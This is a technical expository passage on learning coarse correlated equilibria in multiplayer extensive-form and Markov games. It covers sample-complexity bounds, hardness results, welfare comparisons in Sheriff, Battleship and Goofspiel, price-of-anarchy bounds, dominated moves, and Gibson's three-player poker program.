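With six players and public moves, the last player's $X_iA_i$ is 4,160, slightly more than the number of leaves, so taking the maximum over players saves nothing here compared with trying every path through the tree. The growth also occurs with full feedback, where multiplicative weights needs a number of rounds proportional to $\ln P$. The last player has $2^{20}$ plans when $n=3$ and $2^{1056}$ when $n=6$, so the number of rounds rises 53-fold.

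How much a player's information sets multiply as players are added depends on how much of the others' play that player observes. An extra bidder in a sealed-bid auction adds no information sets for the existing bidders, but an extra poker player multiplies the betting histories that every player must distinguish.

### Schedules, seeds and tests

Balanced CFR, unlike Balanced OMD, requires players to agree on a schedule, because only one of them may explore at a time. If everyone explored at once, each player would measure their moves against opponents' exploratory play instead of the strategies that go into the record. With six players who move twice each, a round takes twelve games.

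Whichever algorithm produced the learned equilibrium, all players must draw the same past round to play it. A 20-bit message is enough to pick one of 600,000 rounds, however many players receive it. In the one-shot game with ten players, storing the strategies from 644 rounds takes 32,200 numbers, while a table of the joint distribution would take 9,765,625. The stored strategies stay smaller than the table for about 195,000 rounds.

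Testing whether the mixture is an equilibrium can take more games than learning it. To test player $i$'s condition, the other players draw a new round from the record for every game and replay it without telling player $i$ which round they drew, while player $i$ searches for a profitable deviation. Player $i$ can use Balanced OMD for the search because the regret bound that Bai and colleagues prove for it holds against any opponents. After about $H^3X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ games, leaving out constants and logarithms, player $i$'s average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of what the best deviation earns, and the players can compare it with the payoff from obeying.

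Only one player can run this test at a time, because a second tester would no longer be following the mixture. The number of test games is therefore proportional to the sum of the $X_iA_i$, not the largest. For the three players of the previous section, whose products were 2,000, 1,000 and 200, testing takes 960,000 games and learning 600,000. With $n$ players whose products are equal, testing takes $n$ times as many games as learning. Players who run the algorithm for the full length given by the theorem's constants can skip the test, but those who stop earlier have no other guarantee.

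### Games in which states recur

In many long games, players do not need a separate decision for every history. Suppose that in the turn-taking game, payoffs depend only on how many players chose the first action. The last player then needs to know only the count so far, which takes $n$ possible values before their first move and $2n$ before their second. With six players, the last player faces 18 situations instead of 2,080.

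Markov games, also called stochastic games, are built on such summaries. At each of $H$ steps, all players see the current state, act at the same time and receive rewards, and the state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Many paths can lead to the same state, so the states do not form a tree. The usual model also has no private information, so results for Markov games and for extensive-form games do not imply one another.

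The main independent learning algorithm for Markov games is V-learning, from Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*. For every state $s$ and step $h$, each player keeps an estimate $V_h(s)$ of their future reward and a small no-regret learner that chooses among their own actions. On the $t$-th visit to $s$ at step $h$, the player acts, receives a reward $r$, sees the next state $s'$ and updates

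$$V_h(s)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\bigl(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\bigr),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

where $\beta_t$ is a bonus that keeps the estimate optimistic. The small learner then receives $r+V_{h+1}(s')$ as the payoff of the action taken. Earlier methods estimated a value for every joint action, which in the example with ten players means 9,765,625 numbers per state and step. V-learning estimates one.

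The choice of $\alpha_t$ gives recent visits more weight because early values of $V_{h+1}$ are poor. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in Q-learning, a single-player method with the same rate, the weights that one visit receives in all later estimates add up to exactly $1+1/H$. An error therefore grows by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H<e$ as it passes back through $H$ steps. With plain averages, the sum of these weights would grow without limit.

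Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where an episode is one play of the game, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions of any player. The best earlier bound was $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. For ten players with five actions each, ten states, five steps and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the earlier formula gives 2.4 trillion episodes and the new one 625,000. The lower bound is of order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than the new bound by a factor of $H^2$. In games where players take turns, $H$ grows with the number of players $n$, so the new bound does too, but polynomially rather than exponentially.

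Playing the learned joint strategy is more complicated than on a tree. The players draw a random past episode, but at each step they replace it with an earlier episode that visited the current state, and use their strategies from that visit. A single random seed broadcast before play lets everyone make the same draws. The joint strategy isn't "Markov", because it depends on the states visited so far and not only on the current state and step.

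Later algorithms produce Markov equilibria, but with weaker bounds. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gave the first such method whose number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of players. It requires shared random bits both during and after learning. By 2024 the best bound was $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, according to *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024). This is $HS$ times the V-learning bound, and comes to 31 million episodes in the example.

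In *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) has each player guard against errors in the model by judging a strategy on its worst result over all transition probabilities near the estimated ones. The number of samples drawn from a simulator still grows with the size of the largest action set, $A$, and not with the product of all the players' action set sizes, but it now grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

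With full feedback, $n$ reappears in the learning rate. The optimistic algorithm in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) uses a rate of $1/(24H^{3/2}n)$, which shrinks as the number of players grows, for the same reason as in one-shot games.

### Which Markov-game equilibria are hard to reach

Whether learning is feasible depends on what the players' joint strategy may depend on.

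| The joint strategy depends on | Result |
|---|---|
| The current state only | PPAD-hard, even with two players |
| The state and the step | About $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| The states so far and a shared seed | About $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| One past episode, drawn at the start, with independent play in each | No polynomial-time method for general games, if PPAD problems are hard; $2^{\Omega(n)}$ episodes if the game is unknown |

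The first row concerns stationary equilibria of games that never end, with later rewards discounted. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that these equilibria are hard to find, using games in which one player acts at a time. The joint strategy depends only on the state, and only one player's action matters in each state, so the mediator has nothing to correlate. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore yields a Nash equilibrium, and finding one is hard because finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in these games.

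*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stationary equilibrium can be hard even without this collapse. In the games it studies, both players affect the rewards but one player controls all changes of state, so real correlation remains possible. Finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when each player has two actions. If the players may instead use a common seed to draw a pair of stationary strategies at the start, no-regret learning finds an equilibrium efficiently. The seed links their behaviour across states, which a rule based only on the current state cannot do.

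The last row of the table is the closest analogue of self-play on trees, where the record of independently chosen strategies is itself the equilibrium. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that, under a standard assumption about PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can give every player vanishing regret in all three-player Markov games. If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ episodes, even with unlimited computing power and one program controlling all the players.

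This is consistent with the bounds for trees, because a regret-minimising player in a Markov game competes with strategies that may depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows with the number of players, as in the turn-taking game. It is also consistent with V-learning, whose players redraw the episode at each step and can therefore mix exponentially many combinations of strategies. But it means that, in general, the strategies played while V-learning is running cannot all have low regret.

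*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies how well independent players can do without shared randomness during learning. With full feedback, their error after $T$ episodes of an $H$-step game is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. For one step, this is the $T^{-3/4}$ rate that optimistic learners reached in one-shot games in 2015. For five steps it is $T^{-3/16}$, so halving the error takes about 40 times as many episodes. In discounted games the distant future matters little, so players can cut the game short, which makes the total number of episodes quasi-polynomial. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD holds, no polynomial-time independent method can reach every inverse-polynomial accuracy.

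### When players read the whole plan

In all these results, players can refuse only before seeing the full recommendation. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies Aumann's stricter condition, NFCE, under which each player reads their entire plan before play. Its algorithm takes time $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, which is polynomial for a fixed number of players $n$ but exponential in $n$.

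The usual method for Markov games is backward induction, which solves the last step first and treats its average payoff as the value of reaching it. This fails here, as a small example shows. Player 1 can stop and receive 5/4, or enter a second stage where the mediator flips a fair coin between outcomes worth 2 and 1 to player 1. Entering is worth 3/2 on average, so backward induction selects it. But if player 1 has read the plan, they know which outcome is coming and will stop whenever it is the one worth 1, which raises their expected payoff from 3/2 to 13/8.

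Under either coarse notion, player 1 has no incentive to refuse the recommendation to enter. Player 1 would have to refuse before learning the coin's result, and stopping then yields only 5/4. If player 1 refuses the second-stage recommendation without seeing it, the best fixed action earns 1 on average, because the players get nothing when their actions don't match.

Anagnostides and colleagues repair backward induction by requiring that, at every stage, a player expects the same payoff whichever action the mediator recommends, so the recommendation carries no information about future payoffs. To find such a distribution, the algorithm tries every combination of promised payoffs on a grid and solves a linear program for each. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, two players have 121 combinations and ten players have about 26 billion. If recommendations must be independent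 across states, the problem is PPAD-hard for many players at an error of order $1/n$, even with two stages and two actions per state. The method relies on everyone seeing the state. Whether a comparably efficient algorithm exists for game trees with private information is open even for two players.

### Aggregates and infinitely many players

In some large games, a player's reward depends on the others only through a total, such as the electricity demand that sets the price. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) lets each player observe this total after every step. A player who knows their own reward function can then work out the immediate reward each of their actions would have earned, however many others contributed to the total. They still don't see which state another action would have led to, so they have to use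 bandit estimates for the future part of its value.

The resulting bound is $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same order as for V-learning. The extra information tightens the analysis within stages of learning when totals are predictable, but it does not improve the worst case. In simulations of a power grid, players could gain less by deviating from the learned strategies than from those learned by earlier versions of V-learning.

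Mean-field games take the number of players to infinity, with players who are interchangeable and each too small to affect the distribution of everyone's states and actions. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, define a coarse correlated equilibrium by a recommended strategy for one representative player and a random path for the population's distribution. The two must be consistent, meaning that, given the path, the player's state and recommended action have the distribution that the path describes. The player must also be unable to gain by declining the recommendation before the path is drawn.

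In the limit of infinitely many players, one deviation condition replaces $n$ of them, and no joint action space remains. The population's path is still random, however, because the moderator's draw affects all players at once. The algorithm of Campi and colleagues alternates between improving the recommendation and raising a penalty on regret, and its error falls like $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ iterations if the best deviation is always unique. A moderator who knows the model runs the algorithm centrally, so the rate does not measure how many games independent players would need. The limit also depends on symmetry, which most extensive-form games with distinct roles and private information lack.

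## What the equilibria are worth

In the matching game, a mediator could secure a total payoff of 10 under NFCCE but only 8 under EFCCE. Farina and colleagues measured this gap in larger games when they introduced EFCCE. They computed the highest total payoff under each notion in three families of two-player games without chance moves.

### Smuggling, naval war and bidding

Sheriff is a bargaining game, one of two test games that Farina and colleagues had designed for EFCE. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) summarises the rules. A Smuggler secretly loads up to $N$ illegal items, then offers the Sheriff a bribe of at most $B$ in each of several rounds. The Sheriff accepts or declines each offer, but only the last round counts. If the Sheriff accepts, the Smuggler earns 5 points per item minus the bribe. If the Sheriff declines,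 the Sheriff inspects the cargo and collects 1 point per item, or pays the Smuggler 1 point if there are none.

In Battleship, each player hides one ship on a grid, and the two take turns firing until a ship sinks. The attacker gains the ship's value and the owner loses a multiple of it, so every sinking lowers the players' combined payoff. The third family is Goofspiel, with the rule that a tie discards the prize.

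| Game | NFCCE | EFCCE | EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, $N=10$, $B=2$, 2 rounds | 13.64 | 9.565 | 9.078 |
| Sheriff, $N=10$, $B=2$, 3 rounds | 13.64 | 10 | 10 |
| Sheriff, $N=20$, $B=5$, 4 rounds | 28.57 | 25 | 25 |
| Battleship, 2×2 grid, 2 shots each | 0 | −2.100 | −2.100 |
| Battleship, 3×2 grid, 4 shots each | 0 | −1.955 | −1.955 |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 21 | 21 | 21 |

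A simple arrangement reaches the 13.64. The mediator has the Smuggler load ten items with probability 3/11 and nothing otherwise, and offer a final bribe of 2 either way, which the Sheriff accepts. A Sheriff who declined the plan and always inspected would expect $\tfrac{3}{11}\cdot10-\tfrac{8}{11}\cdot1=2$, the same as the bribe. To keep the Smuggler from always loading ten items, the mediator draws 0, 1 or 2 at random as the first-round offer, and the Sheriff inspects if the Smuggler offers a different number. A Smuggler who declines the plan, loads ten items and guesses the number expects $\tfrac13\cdot48-\tfrac23\cdot10=9.33$, while one who obeys expects $\tfrac{3}{11}\cdot50-2=11.64$.

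In eight games out of eleven, this arrangement requires the Smuggler to pay a bribe with an empty hold. Under EFCCE, a Smuggler with an empty hold would refuse the last recommendation, offer nothing and collect 1 point from the inspection instead of losing 2. The mediator can still have the Smuggler load two items and pay 2, since the Sheriff would collect only 2 by inspecting. The total is then 10, but the passcode must be harder to guess. With two rounds, loading ten items and guessing is again worth 9.33 to the Smuggler, while obeying is worth only 8. A third round raises the number of passcodes from three to nine, which is enough to deter guessing.

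In Battleship, an NFCCE can ensure that no ship ever sinks. The mediator knows where both ships are and tells each player to miss. A player who declines the plan has to place a ship without knowing where those wasted shots will land. With two shots each on the 2×2 grid, ships worth 1 and losses counted double, declining is worth $-3/16$ to the player who fires first and $-9/16$ to the other. Under EFCCE, a player can accept the safe position and refuse later. The mediator can threaten retaliation after most unauthorised shots, but nobody can retaliate after the last one. (The negative totals in the table do not fit the parameters listed in the paper, which are the ones just used. One sinking would then cost the players 1 in total, so the experiments probably used larger values.)

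In Goofspiel, the maximum total payoff under each equilibrium notion is the sum of all the prizes, so even an EFCE can avoid every tie. The notions are still not equivalent, because with three cards the players can reach some pairs of payoffs under EFCCE but not under EFCE.

EFCCE and EFCE had the same maximum in twelve of the thirteen instances for which Farina and colleagues computed both, and they call EFCCE a tight relaxation of EFCE. That is a finding about these games. In *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, Celli and colleagues give a one-shot game with a gap that can be as large as one likes:

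| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $k$, 0 | $-k^2$, 0 | $-k^2$, 1 |
| **Bottom** | $-k^2$, 0 | 1, 0 | $-k^2$, −1 |

The mediator draws Top–Left or Bottom–Centre with equal probability, for an average total payoff of $(k+1)/2$. If player 2 declines before seeing the recommendation and plays Right, they get 1 or −1 with equal probability. This averages 0, so they gain nothing by declining. But if player 2 hears "Left" first, they know that Right would give them 1 and would gain by switching. The best correlated equilibrium always recommends Bottom–Centre, for a total payoff of 1. With $k=99$, the coarse equilibrium's average total is 50 times as large. EFCCE coincides with NFCCE in a one-shot game, so the whole gap lies between EFCCE and EFCE.

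### The linear programs

Farina and colleagues found these maxima by linear programming. The total payoff is linear in the correlation plan $\xi$, which is one of the program's variables. The difficulty is that the equilibrium condition has one inequality for every strategy a player could use after declining. Linear-programming duality replaces these inequalities with a few new variables.

For NFCCE, let $g_i(I,a)$ be the contribution of the leaves at which $(I,a)$ is player $i$'s last move, if the others follow their plans and player $i$ has declined. This is the sum of $u_i(z)\,\xi_i(\varnothing;z)$ over those leaves. The program adds a variable $v_i(I)$ for each information set and requires

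$$v_i(I)\ \ge\ g_i(I,a)+\sum_{I'\in C(I,a)}v_i(I')\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ at } I.$$

Each $v_i(I)$ is then at least what a player who declined could earn from $I$ onwards. The final constraint for each player is that the sum of $v_i(I)$ over the player's first information sets, plus the payoff from leaves the player reaches without moving, must not exceed the payoff from obeying. The program maximises the total payoff subject to these constraints.

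The EFCCE program needs a separate set of $v$ variables for every information set at which a player might refuse, and the EFCE program needs one for every recommendation that might trigger a deviation. On the largest Sheriff game, with $N=20$ and $B=7$, the NFCCE program took six and a half hours, the EFCCE program took twelve, and the EFCE program ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB.

All three programs also need constraints to ensure that $\xi$ comes from a real distribution over plans. For two-player games without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges showed that a polynomial number of equations is enough. They apply one player's sequence-form constraints separately for each compatible sequence of the other player. The programs can therefore be solved in polynomial time for these games. With chance moves or a third player, some vectors satisfy these equations even though no distribution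 over plans produces them, and the known exact descriptions can be exponentially long.

### Why the best equilibrium is hard to find

A reduction from satisfiability (SAT) shows that this difficulty is not specific to linear programs. SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list. A clause such as "$x$ or not $y$" is satisfied if at least one of its parts is true.

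The game built from a list of $m$ clauses works as follows:

1. Chance picks one clause at random and shows it to player 1.
2. Player 1 picks one part of the clause, such as "not $y$".
3. Player 2 sees only which variable player 1 picked, and declares it true or false.
4. Both players get 1 if the declaration makes the chosen part true, and 0 otherwise.

Player 2 has one information set per variable, so player 2's plan is a complete assignment. If the assignment satisfies every clause, player 1 can always pick a true part, and the total is 2. Otherwise at least one clause fails, and the total is at most $2(1-1/m)$. For the clauses "not $x$", "$x$ or $y$" and "$x$ or not $y$", which no assignment satisfies together, the best total is $4/3$. When the total is 2, no player can gain from any deviation, so the same game proves NP-hardness for NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE.

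In *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, Celli and colleagues add an opening move that makes it hard even to approximate the best total payoff. Player 1 may choose Out, which gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 $-1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small. If some assignment satisfies all clauses, there is still an NFCCE with total payoff 2. If none does, entering the game earns player 1 at most $1-1/m$ on average. Player 1 can earn 1 by declining the recommendations and choosing Out, so every NFCCE must recommend Out with certainty, for a total payoff of $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that guaranteed any polynomial fraction of the best total could distinguish these two cases and so solve SAT. The argument also covers EFCCEs and EFCEs, since they are all NFCCEs.

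Without chance moves, a third player can fill the role of chance in choosing the clause. This player may let player 1 name the clause, or bet on which one player 1 will name. A correct bet earns $m$ and a wrong one loses $m/(m-1)$, so betting is profitable unless player 1 names all clauses equally often.

In 2025, Cheval and colleagues showed that deciding whether an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff exists is NP-complete in games with chance moves and any number of players. This holds for NFCCE, EFCCE, EFCE and both agent-form notions, AFCE and its coarse version. For the agent-form notions, it holds even with two players and no chance moves. NP-completeness also limits how hard the problem can be, because whenever such an equilibrium exists, one has a description short enough to check in polynomial time.

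For NFCE, where players read their whole plans in advance, Cheval and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. In their construction, the mediator assigns true or false to $n$ variables. One player's plan reveals the values of the earlier variables, and the player may then bet at even odds on the next. The mediator can deter these bets only by making both values equally likely each time, so a good equilibrium may have to mix $2^n$ assignments. The result requires chance moves. Cheval and colleagues also claimed it for games without chance moves, but withdrew that claim after finding a gap in the proof.

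For a game given as a table, a linear program easily finds the best correlated equilibrium, while the best Nash equilibrium is hard to find. For a game given as a tree, the best NFCE is at least as hard to find as the best Nash equilibrium. It is strictly harder unless two complexity classes are equal, and most researchers think they are not.

### What learners are guaranteed

Polynomial-time learners can reach some NFCCE, but unless P = NP they cannot always reach a good one. CFR-Jr's results in three-player Goofspiel ranged from 73% to 100% of the best total. In some games, however, every coarse equilibrium is reasonably good. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a general way to prove this.

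Suppose players want to minimise costs, and let $C(s)$ be the sum of their costs $C_i(s)$ when they play the strategies $s$. The game is smooth with constants $\alpha>0$ and $0\le\beta<1$ if, for all combinations $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\ \le\ \alpha\,C(s^*)+\beta\,C(s).$$

On the left, each player in turn switches to $s^*_i$ while the others stay at $s$. Now take $s^*$ to be the cheapest combination and draw $s$ from a coarse correlated equilibrium. No player gains by declining and playing $s^*_i$, so

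$$\mathbb E[C(s)]=\sum_i\mathbb E[C_i(s)]\ \le\ \sum_i\mathbb E[C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})]\ \le\ \alpha\,C(s^*)+\beta\,\mathbb E[C(s)].$$

Rearranging gives $\mathbb E[C(s)]\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\,C(s^*)$. If every player's average regret over a record of play is at most $\varepsilon$, the bound rises by $n\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$. The players do not need to know $s^*$, because their regret is low relative to every fixed alternative.

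Roughgarden's main example is congestion games in which each resource's cost rises linearly with the number of users. If $y$ players use a resource in $s^*$ and $z$ use it in $s$, each player who switches to that resource shares it with at most $z$ others. The inequality $y(z+1)\le\frac53y^2+\frac13z^2$, which holds for all nonnegative integers $y$ and $z$, then gives $\alpha=5/3$ and $\beta=1/3$. The total cost of learned play is therefore at most $5/2$ times the optimum.

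In one such game, four drivers each choose one of six roads, numbered 0 to 5, and a driver's cost is the number of drivers on the same road. If they all choose different roads, each has a cost of 1, which is optimal. Now suppose a mediator flips a coin to pick the even or the odd roads, then randomly assigns two drivers to one of those three roads and one driver to each of the others. Each driver's expected cost is $3/2$. A driver who declines the recommendation before seeing it and picks any fixed road also has an expected cost of $3/2$, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, with a cost 50% above the optimum. A driver who had seen the recommendation would switch between even and odd, since the roads in the other group are all empty.

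When players maximise payoffs, the corresponding bound is a fraction of the best total. That fraction is one half in a class of games that includes one where firms choose where to build facilities. It is also one half in simultaneous second-price auctions, if extra items add less and less value and no bidder's bids on any set of items add up to more than the set is worth to them.

In other games, the method gives weak bounds or none. When players build a network and their cost is infinite if it is disconnected, a single switch from $s$ to $s^*$ can disconnect it, so no finite constants work. In the matching game, the method guarantees only 22% of the best total, although every NFCCE achieves at least 40%. In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden derive a refined condition for coarse correlated equilibria that can improve such bounds. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero,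 so a bound on it doesn't measure how well anyone plays.

The derivation for NFCCE applies to any tree whose table of plans is smooth, but proving smoothness for all combinations of plans can be difficult. In games with private information, it would be easier to check only the simpler games that result when everyone's information is public. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, proves that bounds obtained this way carry over to Nash equilibria of the full game when players' private types are independent. They do not carry over in general when types are correlated.

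### Dominated moves

Moulin and Vial's game showed that coarse equilibria can include dominated moves. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, asks whether learners end up playing such moves. In one of Gibson's examples, only player 1's payoffs matter:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 |

A coarse equilibrium can recommend C a quarter of the time, although B strictly dominates it, paying 1 more against either column.

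Standard learning rules, however, stop playing C. In every round, the regret for C falls 1 point further behind the regret for B. Regret matching keeps the regret for B below $3\sqrt{3T}$ in this game, so the regret for C is negative after 27 rounds. The learner then no longer chooses C, provided that when no regret is positive, the rule avoids actions whose regret is below the highest. The same holds for strategies that become dominated once other dominated strategies are gone.

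For CFR, Gibson proves a similar result about single actions. An action at an information set is strictly dominated if some other way of playing from there does better against all opponent strategies that allow the set to be reached. In two-player Kuhn poker, with a Jack, a Queen and a King, calling a bet with the Jack is strictly dominated because the Jack always loses. A strategy that includes this call is not strictly dominated as a whole, because the call makes no difference against an opponent who never bets. Looking at single actions therefore catches more mistakes than looking at whole strategies.

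CFR plays a dominated action in a vanishing share of rounds if two conditions hold. First, opponents must keep reaching the action's information set often enough, because counterfactual regret barely changes when they don't. Second, rounds in which some information set has no positive regret must become rare. Gibson could not prove that the second condition always holds, but found that such rounds became rarer in experiments.

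This reply answers the objection for strictly dominated moves, but many games have few of them. Avoiding them can also lower the total. In the matching game, d is strictly dominated after a match, and when player 1 switches to c, the value of the match falls from 10 to 8.

The average strategy, which CFR normally outputs, can be dominated even when learners have no regret. Suppose player 1 scores 4 points with A against a and 0 against b, 0 with B against a and 4 against b, and 3 with C against either. If the players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b), player 1 scores 4 every round and has no regret. But player 1's average strategy, half A and half B, has an expected score of only 2 against any opponent, so C dominates it. For games with more than two players, Gibson therefore suggests using CFR's latest strategy instead of the average. This also halves the memory, since the program no longer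 has to store the average.

### Playing against strangers

In a two-player zero-sum game, a learned average strategy is useful on its own. If both players' average regret was at most $\varepsilon$ in training, player 1's average strategy earns at least the value of the game minus $2\varepsilon$ against any opponent. Gibson extends part of this result to nearly zero-sum games. If the two payoffs always sum to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the average strategies form a $2(\varepsilon+\delta)$-approximate Nash equilibrium.

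In general, an NFCCE only protects a player against regretting their own choice while everyone else follows the joint distribution. A newcomer who hasn't seen the mediator's draw, or who was trained in a different run, doesn't follow that distribution. With three players, even a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives no protection against this. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from both others pays each of them 1. Always choosing heads is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone gets 0, and learners who settle on it have no regret. But if the other two players come from a group that always chooses tails, a player trained to choose heads loses 2 every time. No other strategy guarantees 0 either, because if both opponents always choose the same side and the player doesn't know which, the best the player can guarantee is an average loss of 1, by flipping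 a coin.

CFR has nevertheless produced strong poker programs for more than two players. Gibson's program for three-player limit Texas hold'em won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition and beat the winners from earlier years. The full game has more than $10^{17}$ decision states, so Gibson trained the program on a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical but distinguishes them more finely in the situations estimated to matter most. A version of the program that used only the latest strategy played equally well after a quarter of the training time.

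These wins show that the strategies beat particular strong opponents, but not that they are close to an equilibrium of the full game or how they would do against two opponents who cooperate. The wins also don't demonstrate the value of correlation, because each program played its own strategy without a mediator. Avoiding dominated actions may explain some of the success, since it was enough to win a mock tournament that Gibson ran in a small poker game. In three-player hold'em, however, Gibson could identify only obvious mistakes of this kind, such as folding the best hand. The structure of poker may also help, because when one of three players folds, the other two have directly opposed interests for the rest of the hand.
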